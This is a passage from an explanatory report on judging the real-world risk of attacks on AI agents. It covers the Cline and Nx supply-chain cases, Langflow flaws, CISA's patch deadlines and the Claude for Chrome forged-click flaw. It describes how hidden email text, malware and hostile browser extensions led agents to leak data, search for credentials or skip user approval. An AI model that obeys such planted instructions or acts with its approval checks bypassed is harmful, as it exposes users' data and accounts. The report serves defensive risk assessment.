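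The altered release was version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without asking the user, and was otherwise the same as the previous version. Cline replaced it after about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security firm StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. The number of people affected was probably lower, because automated systems also download packages. Microsoft noticed a small increase in OpenClaw installations that day.

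Cline found that nobody had taken any user data. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the altered release did not start its background service. But the harm was small mainly because the attacker chose to install something harmless. The attacker could have used the same credential to install a program that stole passwords. Before 9 February, the flaw also exposed the credentials for Cline's code editor extension, which had about 5 million installations.

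The credential still worked on 17 February because Cline had deleted the wrong one eight days earlier. Its staff checked a management page, which showed no active credentials, and then told Khan that users didn't need to take any action. This was an honest mistake, but it shows that a vendor's assurance is unreliable when its checks are inadequate. Cline now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on the management page. It has also removed the AI assistants it used to sort issues.

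The Cline attack resembles the demonstrations that Guan published two months later against agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. In each case, an agent read text that any stranger could write, and an attacker could reach valuable credentials through it. So at least one real attacker used this method before the vendors in Guan's research had warned their users about it.

### Amazon Q and Nx

In two incidents in 2025, attackers tried to use coding agents against the people who had installed them. Both attackers tampered with software the victims trusted, so neither needed an agent to come across a hostile email or web page.

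In July 2025, somebody got instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding agent. The instructions reached users' computers, but Amazon said that the added code did not run because it contained an error, and that no customer had lost anything.

In August 2025, an attacker published credential-stealing versions of Nx, a tool developers use to build software. The malware also looked for coding agents on the victim's computer, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and started them with their permission prompts switched off. It told them to look for files that might contain passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets. It then posted the stolen data publicly through the victim's GitHub account.

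The malware was already running with the user's privileges and could have searched the files itself, so the agents mainly saved the attacker from writing a good search program. A model that ignored every instruction in web pages and emails would still have been vulnerable, because the malware sent its instructions the way a user would.

### Langflow

The KEV catalogue records a different kind of attack, on software used to build agents. One target is Langflow, an open-source program that lets people build agents by connecting models, tools and data on screen. In *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), CrowdSec, a security firm that pools reports of attacks from its users' machines, counted six Langflow flaws in the catalogue as of 27 August 2026.

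News reports give other totals, partly because they count on different dates and partly because some include exploited flaws that CISA has not listed. The table below lists five of the six. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) and GCVE reproduce the first two entries from CISA's data. The Hacker News' *CISA Adds Exploited Langflow and Trend Micro Apex One Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) covered the third, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Langflow security advisory (AV26-670)* (2026) the fourth, and ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) the fifth.

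| Flaw | Date listed | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 5 May 2025 | Run code on the server without logging in |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 25 March 2026 | Run code on the server with a single web request, without logging in |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 21 May 2026 | Run code and take over the system |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 7 July 2026 | Log in as one user and run another user's agent or workflow |
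| CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 | Combine several functions to run code without logging in |

The sixth is probably CVE-2026-5027, which let an attacker write files to restricted locations on the server. The Stack reported that attackers were using it a week before CISA listed it.

These attacks exploit ordinary mistakes in web software, such as a missing login check or unchecked input from visitors, and none requires persuading a model. The July flaw is a kind of bug that websites had long before language models existed. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-55255*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the server runs whichever workflow a request specifies, even if it belongs to someone else.

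If the school's assistant ran on Langflow, an attacker could steal stored passwords by sending a request directly to the server, without writing a catalogue. The assistant would read nothing unusual, so even a model that never obeyed planted text would not prevent the theft. For the same reason, six entries in the catalogue don't show how often prompt injection succeeds.

Langflow servers are attractive targets because they often hold keys to paid AI services and connections to company databases. CrowdSec adds that many begin as internal prototypes run by developers and end up reachable from the internet without a security team's oversight.

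### How fast attackers moved

Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that the advisory for CVE-2026-33017, a flaw in Langflow, came out on 17 March 2026. The security firm Sysdig saw attackers scanning for vulnerable servers about 20 hours later and exploiting the flaw within 21 hours. After 24 hours they were collecting configuration files and databases, where passwords and keys are often stored.

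Nobody had published a proof of concept. Endor Labs believes attackers worked out the exploit from the advisory, which had to include enough detail for users to understand the problem. CISA listed the flaw eight days after the advisory, so a company that waited for the listing would have responded a week after the attacks began.

By contrast, CrowdSec saw no attempt to exploit another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33497, until 19 August, although the advisory published on 20 March included a working one-line example. The flaw lets a stranger read files on the server, including the key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. With that key, the attacker can later create a valid administrator login.

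CrowdSec turned on its detection rule for this flaw on 3 August, so it could have missed earlier attempts. Even so, the 20-hour figure is a poor basis for a general rule, because attackers exploited one flaw within a day without a public example and apparently left the other alone for months although a public example was available.

CrowdSec recorded 457 reports of matching requests in 12 days, and over nearly the same period it counted 275 internet addresses sending them. One attacker can use many addresses. Of 251 addresses that CrowdSec examined more closely, 157 belonged to Amazon's data centres in Dublin, which suggests that a few people were renting many machines. CrowdSec could not confirm that any request had succeeded. The requests had largely stopped by 30 August, but an attacker who had already copied a key would not have needed to send more.

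Attacks on this kind of software continued through the autumn. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 1 September that attackers were using another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0768, to run code without logging in. Three days later, *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported that CISA had listed exploited flaws in LiteLLM, the gateway described earlier, in the web framework Starlette, and in the workflow automation tool Kestra.

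Attackers also still use old flaws. Social media posts from November 2026, collected by Intruder, describe an attack using CVE-2025-3248 on a decoy server run by the security firm VulnCheck, 18 months after CISA listed the flaw. The attack came from an internet address that Microsoft had linked to a campaign using AI agents, and according to one post, the attacker wanted keys for AI services. The attacker in that campaign was using the agents, which is a different problem from an attacker hijacking somebody else's agent.

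### What the record can miss

Outsiders could reconstruct much of the Cline attack because the hostile issue, the failed release jobs and the altered package were all public. But somebody later deleted the code that the issue pointed to, according to Enterprise Security Tech. If the same attack had hit a company's private project, people outside the company would probably never have heard of it.

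The company might not notice either, since a hijacked agent's actions often look normal in the logs. To recognise an attack, an investigator needs to know what the agent had just read and which passage led it to send the file. The log helps little if it records only the action, or if the vendor deletes the text after a few days. Without that information, the school might blame the secretary for a careless email.

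Victims who notice an attack may keep quiet. A company may worry about its customers and possible lawsuits, or not know whom to tell. Even a company that reports a data breach may not mention that an agent was involved. Public cases could therefore be a small fraction of the total. If one victim in 20 noticed and half of those reported it publicly, a thousand successful attacks would produce only 25 public reports. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the number of public reports can't be used to estimate how many attacks there have been.

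CISA calls its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* the authoritative source on flaws exploited in the wild, but the delay over CVE-2026-5027 shows that it can be slow to add flaws that attackers are already using. It also leaves out flaws without a CVE, which excludes many prompt injections. The catalogue therefore records attacks on the software around a model much better than attacks that manipulate the model's decisions.

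Gaps in the public record do not justify assuming that secret attacks are common. Security companies have also inflated the record by counting jokes and puzzles as attacks. Better logs would help correct both errors. If the school's assistant kept a copy of each message it read alongside each action it took, the school could search for the catalogue, see whether the assistant had opened it, and check whether the phone list was then sent outside the school.

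## Judging how much risk a demonstration shows

Readers can't judge a new demonstration by looking for victims, because the public record of attacks has too many gaps. Suppose the school's head teacher reads that a researcher has hijacked the email assistant the school uses. Even if the report is accurate, the attack could be very unlikely to reach the school, or it could be one that any stranger could carry out the next morning. The head teacher can usually tell which is closer to the truth by asking seven questions.

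1. What must the attacker already have?
2. What must the user do?
3. Which permissions does the agent need?
4. How many people run that set-up?
5. What does the attacker gain?
6. Would a cheaper attack give the same result?
7. Would anyone notice the misuse?

### Working through the questions

The risk usually depends most on what the attacker must already have. The uniform catalogue attack requires only the school's email address, which is on its website. An attack that requires a staff password, or a hostile program on the secretary's computer, can't begin until some other attack has succeeded. Each further condition reduces the number of possible victims. If one school in ten has the vulnerable version and one in ten has turned off a warning, about one in 100 meets both conditions, assuming the two are unrelated. Often they are related, because people who turn off one safeguard are probably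 more likely to turn off others.

Requiring a user action offers little protection if the user would take that action anyway. People buy an email assistant to summarise their mail, so an attack triggered by such a request is nearly as dangerous as one that needs no action. The label "zero-click" doesn't reliably identify attacks that need no action, because researchers have also applied it to attacks that still need the user to do something, such as EchoLeak and the attack on Windsurf.

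The head teacher can check permissions in the assistant's settings. If the assistant can't send mail without approval, the attack won't work as demonstrated, although a variation might use another permission. The number of people with the same set-up matters to the vendor and to an attacker deciding whether the work is worthwhile, but a single school mainly needs to know whether it has that set-up.

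The attacker's gain depends on what the agent can reach, how long the effect lasts and how far it spreads. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes two demonstrations from 2024 that went beyond a single theft. In one, hostile text in an email made an assistant copy the text into outgoing messages, where it could take over other people's assistants. In the other, a web page planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, so they affected later conversations.

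Comparing a demonstrated attack with simpler ones helps to separate the risk the agent adds from risks the user already had. A stranger could skip the hidden text, pose as the head teacher and ask the secretary for the phone list. If one secretary in 20 would send it, the assistant, which sent the list in 35% of test runs, would make the theft about seven times as likely to succeed. By contrast, the coding agents that the Nx malware started added little to what the malware could already do.

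Finally, an attack that nobody notices can continue for longer, and others can't learn from it because nobody reports it. The school would probably notice a strange email in the secretary's sent folder, but it might never notice that the assistant had left one message out of a summary.

### What the scoring systems measure

Published scores can answer some of these questions, but security teams use four systems that measure different things.

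| System | What it gives | Where it fits agents badly |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Severity if somebody exploits the flaw, from 0 to 10 | It has no place for an attack success rate |
| EPSS | The estimated chance of exploitation in the next 30 days | It covers only flaws with a CVE, and depends on sensors that can recognise an attack |
| KEV | Confirmation that real attackers have exploited the flaw | It leaves out flaws without a CVE |
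| SSVC | A decision, such as how soon to fix the flaw | It relies on yes-or-no answers that are often unclear for an agent |

The base CVSS score, which people usually publish, describes what happens when an attack works. An attack that succeeds once in 50 attempts can therefore score as high as one that succeeds nearly every time. The score also doesn't reflect how many people use the product. CVSS allows adjustments for known exploitation and for a particular organisation's set-up, but press releases rarely include them. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the vendor will treat the flaw as urgent. Anthropic scored the flaw in its GitHub review tool at 9.4 but issued no advisory for it.

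EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, is a statistical model run by FIRST, an international association of security teams that also maintains CVSS. It is trained on records of past exploitation, much of which come from sensors that match network traffic against known attacks. This method works well for flaws like those in Langflow, where the attacker sends a recognisable request to a server. But a prompt injection can be a paragraph of English in an email, with little for a sensor to match. A low EPSS score for a prompt injection flaw could therefore mean either that attackers are ignoring it or that their attacks are going undetected.

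Security teams need some way to choose which flaws to fix first, because attackers exploit so few of them. *Understanding Risk*, part of a guide for security teams, collects estimates of the share of known vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, which range from under 3% to 5.5%. A team that rushed to fix everything with a high CVSS score would spend most of its time on flaws that attackers never exploit.

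SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, produces a decision instead of a number. The user answers a few questions about the flaw and follows the answers through a decision tree. Organisations can use different trees, since a hospital and a software company may reasonably make different decisions about the same flaw. One question is whether attackers can automate the exploit, which CISA's *Unlocking Vulnrichment* explains as whether they can use a flaw "at will" or need some setup each time. An attacker could automatically email the uniform catalogue to 1,000 schools, but the attack would work at only some of them, and the definition doesn't make clear whether that counts as automatable.

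### CISA's deadlines

The most important use of SSVC is now in a US government order, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026). Issued on 10 June, it sets how quickly federal civilian agencies must fix flaws, though it doesn't cover national security systems. CISA says it made the change because attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. It wants agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and put off the others.

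The deadline depends on the system's exposure, whether the vulnerability is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and whether it gives them partial or total control of the system. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations in eight rows.

| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
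|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, with forensic check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, with forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, with forensic check |

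The forensic check requires the agency to also look for signs that somebody has already broken in. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the deadlines depend on the circumstances, so an agency that takes a system off the internet may get more time. CISA's accompanying guidance recommends collecting evidence before installing the patch. For an AI agent, that evidence should include the text the agent read.

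Agencies must start meeting the deadlines by 7 December 2026, 180 days after the date of the order. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its matching rules.

The table is awkward to apply to an assistant like the school's. Suppose a federal agency runs the same assistant, and the flaw has a CVE but isn't in the KEV catalogue. The attacker gets one phone list, so the control is partial. If the agency's staff decide that attackers can automate the exploit and that the assistant is publicly exposed, they have 14 days to fix the flaw. If they decide neither is true, they can wait for the next major upgrade.

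CERT/CC considers a system exposed if untrusted people can access it over a public network. By that definition, the agency's assistant could reasonably be classified either way. A stranger can't log in to it, and a scan of the agency's internet addresses might not find it, but a stranger can get text to it by sending an email. It is more sensible to classify an agent that reads outside mail as exposed, because text is all the attacker needs to deliver.

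Another problem is that the definition of partial control includes exploits that give the attacker only a low chance of total control. An attack that takes over the whole computer in one attempt out of 50 might count as partial, even though the attacker could send 50 emails. For an exposed system and an automated attack, that classification would extend the deadline from three days to 14.

Agencies may also have to find some of the answers themselves. CISA says it publishes the answers on KEV status, automation and impact for every CVE, but VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found SSVC data for only 45.8% of CVEs. Flaws without a CVE have no published answers, and the flaws in all three GitHub agents in Guan's research had no CVE.

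### What silence shows

Often the only evidence about exploitation is that nobody has reported any. How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone would have noticed and told the public.

Suppose attackers are exploiting 300 out of 1,000 flaws. The chance that any one flaw is being exploited is then 30% before anyone looks for reports. All the figures here are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones for agents.

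| | Exploitation comes to light 20% of the time | Exploitation comes to light 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited, with a public report | 60 | 270 |
| Exploited, with no report | 240 | 30 |
| Not exploited | 700 | 700 |
| Chance that a flaw with no reports is being exploited | 240 of 940, or 26% | 30 of 730, or 4% |

A lack of reported attacks is strong evidence that attackers aren't using a flaw if exploitation is easy to detect, but it barely changes the estimate if exploitation is hard to detect. If *p* is the initial chance of exploitation and *d* is the chance that exploitation would come to light, the chance of exploitation given no reports is *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

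The starting estimate also matters. If it were 5%, close to the share of ordinary flaws that attackers exploit, a lack of reported attacks would lower it to 4% with poor detection and to 0.5% with good detection. People who disagree about whether attackers are interested can therefore still disagree after considering the same lack of reports, even if they all calculate correctly.

A lack of reports is also much stronger evidence against a large campaign than against a small one. If one victim in 20 notices and half of those report it, as in the earlier example, each victim has a 2.5% chance of producing a report. With only one victim, silence lowers a 30% estimate to 29.5%. With 50 victims who notice and report independently, the chance of at least one report is about 72%, and silence lowers the estimate to 11%. A year without reports would therefore be fairly good evidence that nobody is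 robbing hundreds of schools, but almost no evidence about whether a single attacker is targeting one school.

The time since publication matters too. On the day an advisory comes out, there has been no time for attacks, let alone for anyone to investigate and report them. A vendor's statement that it has seen no exploitation is useful evidence only if the vendor could have detected exploitation, as Microsoft probably could with EchoLeak.

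### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome, also called Claude in Chrome, is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read pages and click buttons in the user's logged-in accounts. In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security found that another extension could make Claude for Chrome start certain tasks. This finding is a good test of the seven questions because the news reports were alarming and the conditions were unusually clear.

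The problem began with an earlier flaw, which LayerX found in late April. Claude for Chrome trusted anything running on Anthropic's website, claude.ai, without checking who was responsible for it, so a hostile extension could give Claude its own instructions. Anthropic responded in May by allowing only nine fixed tasks (The Hacker News, 2026). Three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar, three operate other companies' websites, such as Salesforce, and three are practice exercises for new users.

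Manifold showed that a program could still start any of the nine by faking a click on the page. Browsers flag fake clicks, but Claude for Chrome didn't check the flag. As Malwarebytes explained in *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), Anthropic had changed which requests an outsider could make without changing who could make them.

| Question | Answer for the forged click |
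|---|---|
| What must the attacker already have? | An extension in the victim's browser that can run code on claude.ai |
| What must the user do? | By default, approve a task they didn't start. Nothing, if they have let Claude act without asking |
| Which permissions does the agent need? | Control of the browser, which is on by default after set-up, and logged-in accounts |
| How many people run that set-up? | Unknown, but a small part of the extension's users |
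| What does the attacker gain? | One of nine fixed tasks starts, including some that read private data |
| Would a cheaper attack do? | Yes, if the hostile extension can already read the user's mail itself |
| Would anyone notice? | Probably, if Claude asks for approval. Perhaps not, if it doesn't |

The most important condition is that the attack requires a malicious extension. Hexnode, which sells device-management software, emphasises that there is no direct remote attack, since the attacker must first persuade someone to install the extension. People do install malicious extensions, and a legitimate one can become malicious if its owner sells it, but getting an extension installed is still much harder than sending an email.

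How much risk Claude adds also depends on which sites the hostile extension can access. Many extensions ask for access to every website the user visits, and a hostile one with that access could read Gmail directly. The flaw matters more when the extension has access only to claude.ai, because it could use Claude to reach accounts it couldn't open itself. It would also look fairly harmless to a user checking its permissions.

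What the attacker would gain is less clear. Manifold demonstrated the fake click by running a few lines of code on the claude.ai page and confirming that Claude for Chrome accepted it. The click could start a task that reads mail, but The Hacker News doesn't describe how the contents would reach the attacker. Some tasks could cause harm even if the attacker received no data. According to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*, the Gmail task can click unsubscribe links, and another can change sales records in Salesforce.

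Manifold scored the flaw at 7.7 on CVSS in the default mode, where the user has to approve the task, and at 9.6 when the user has turned on "Act without asking". The difference is reasonable, but neither score reflects how few people meet the conditions for an attack. VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reported that the Chrome Web Store listed more than 3 million users for Anthropic's extension. Suppose, with invented fractions, that one in 1,000 of them also had a hostile extension with the right access, and that one in ten of those let Claude act without asking. About 300 people would then be open to the attack that needs no approval, so a headline using the 3 million figure would greatly overstate the number at risk.

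The same VPN Central article describes an earlier flaw that researchers at the security company Koi found. It let a hostile website give Claude instructions as soon as the user visited the page, with no click and no second extension. Anthropic patched it. Koi's attack could reach far more people than one that needs a second extension, because getting somebody to visit a web page is much easier than getting them to install software.

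### Anthropic's response

One of the two problems Manifold reported on 21 May was that a setting in the address of Claude's side panel could make it start without asking for permission. Only the extension could create such an address, so an attacker would need another flaw to use it.

Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day. It later closed the report about fake clicks because it was already tracking the underlying problem under LayerX's report, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It also closed the report about the side panel as informative, saying the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had already asked it to run unattended.

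Closing the side-panel report is easy to defend because no attacker could reach the setting. Manifold's suggestion to remove the setting is still sensible, since it would make some future flaws worse. Closing the fake-click report as a duplicate was reasonable record-keeping, but it protects users only if the original report leads to a fix. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June. Manifold then checked version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and found the relevant code unchanged after eight releases. The Hacker News confirmed this in the same version.

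As of 14 July, the news site had found no CVE, advisory or public response from Anthropic to Manifold's findings, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a fix was coming or Anthropic had decided to accept the remaining risk. Manifold said that one added line of code would reject fake clicks, so the effort required doesn't justify the delay. However, that line wouldn't solve the broader problem of trusting whatever runs on claude.ai, which may be why Anthropic wanted to handle the two reports together.

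Manifold classified the attack as indirect prompt injection, but this stretches the term, because the instructions Claude followed were Anthropic's own. The attack worked the same way with three Claude models, so a model that perfectly resisted hostile text would have been just as vulnerable.

For most users in July, the flaw was real but not urgent. Anyone who had turned on "Act without asking" had good reason to turn it off, and everyone had reason to review which extensions could read claude.ai. TechRadar reported the researchers' warning that misuse might be hard to detect because the browser's activity and network connections could look normal, so the lack of known victims was weak evidence that nobody had tried to exploit the flaw.

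A reader also has to update a judgement of risk when circumstances change. Anthropic took the extension out of beta in late August, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). In September, Ofonagoro reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (2026) that hostile extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude. An attacker could now hope to reach several companies' users with one kind of extension.

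In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to the Claude application on a computer. An extension that could control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on that computer, or on a different computer signed in to the same account. A malicious extension on an employee's home computer could therefore run code on their work laptop. The attacker needed much the same foothold as in Manifold's demonstration but gained far more. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman, whose company sells security products, argues that other Claude features share its design.

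### Demonstrations counted as attacks

Databases and headlines often present demonstrations as actual attacks. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that collects AI news and labels each event an "incident" if harm has occurred or a "hazard" if it plausibly could. In October 2025, researchers at the security company NeuralTrust showed that the address bar in OpenAI's Atlas browser could mistake a malformed web address for a trusted command from the user. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* labels this an incident, on the grounds that the harm is real because "the vulnerability exists and can be exploited".

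By that reasoning, every working proof of concept would be an incident, and the two labels would mean the same thing. The monitor also rates the 13 news articles listed under this entry inconsistently, with nine as incidents, three as hazards and one as background information. According to a note on the page, an AI wrote the explanations. The OECD also warns readers not to report them as its official view, but a researcher who downloads the totals may never see either note.

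Two months later the monitor labelled a similar story about Atlas a hazard because no specific harm had occurred. But OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* includes an article from the Argentine broadcaster Cadena 3 that the monitor rates as an incident, citing "realized harms" that include a resignation email. That email came from OpenAI's controlled demonstration, in which nobody lost a job. The monitor's explanation for another article in the same entry correctly describes the email as a mock-up.

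Headlines also went beyond the evidence when they described hostile web pages as "actively hijacking" AI agents. The collections published by Google, Unit 42 and Forcepoint contained plenty of hostile text but no recorded case of an agent following its instructions.

Academic papers can also blur the difference between demonstrations and real attacks. Brodt and colleagues, including Bruce Schneier, argue that prompt injection has grown into a new kind of malware, which they call promptware. They base this on 36 "studies and real-world incidents" from February 2023 to January 2026, but for much of the paper they call all 36 "incidents". Their list includes EchoLeak, which Microsoft said nobody had exploited, and many other demonstrations by security firms and universities.

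According to the paper, only one of the 36 caused a real financial loss. In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. Freysa was a public game in which people paid to send the agent messages, and whoever talked it into releasing the money could keep it. The paper therefore identifies no case in which an attacker harmed someone who hadn't agreed to take part.

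Brodt and colleagues divide an attack into seven steps, from getting hostile text into the agent to achieving the attacker's goal, and count how many steps each case covers. None of the three cases from 2023 covered four or more steps, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 since then. These counts are good evidence that researchers can now build more elaborate attacks against real products, but poor evidence of what criminals are doing. Even the trend among researchers may be exaggerated, because Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases and elaborate demonstrations attract more attention.

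Readers can avoid most of these errors by checking each case in a list for a person or organisation that lost something, and for evidence that they hadn't agreed to the test. If the source mentions only the researchers and the vendor, the case is probably a demonstration.

### Dismissing a flaw because nobody has suffered

The opposite error is to treat a flaw as harmless until a victim appears. Khan could not have named a victim when he first wrote to Cline, but a hostile issue appeared within a month. Attackers began exploiting one of the Langflow flaws within a day of the advisory.

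CISA avoids this mistake by treating confirmed exploitation as just one reason to fix a flaw quickly. An agency has three days to fix a flaw that isn't in the KEV catalogue if the system is publicly exposed and an attacker can automate the exploit and gain total control. The worst flaws that attackers are known to be using have the same deadline.

Waiting for victims makes even less sense for agents, because the victims may not know what happened to them. It also means the evidence comes from harm to whoever the attacker chooses first, which at the school would be the parents.

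The sensible response depends on how likely an attack is and how burdensome the precaution would be. Requiring approval before the assistant writes to a new address takes the secretary a few clicks a week. That is worth doing even if the chance of an attack this year is only 4%, because the school can't get the phone numbers back once they have leaked. Taking the assistant away from all the staff would be much more disruptive, and the head teacher could reasonably want stronger grounds for it, such as a demonstration that works on the school's own settings and a vendor that has refused to fix the problem.
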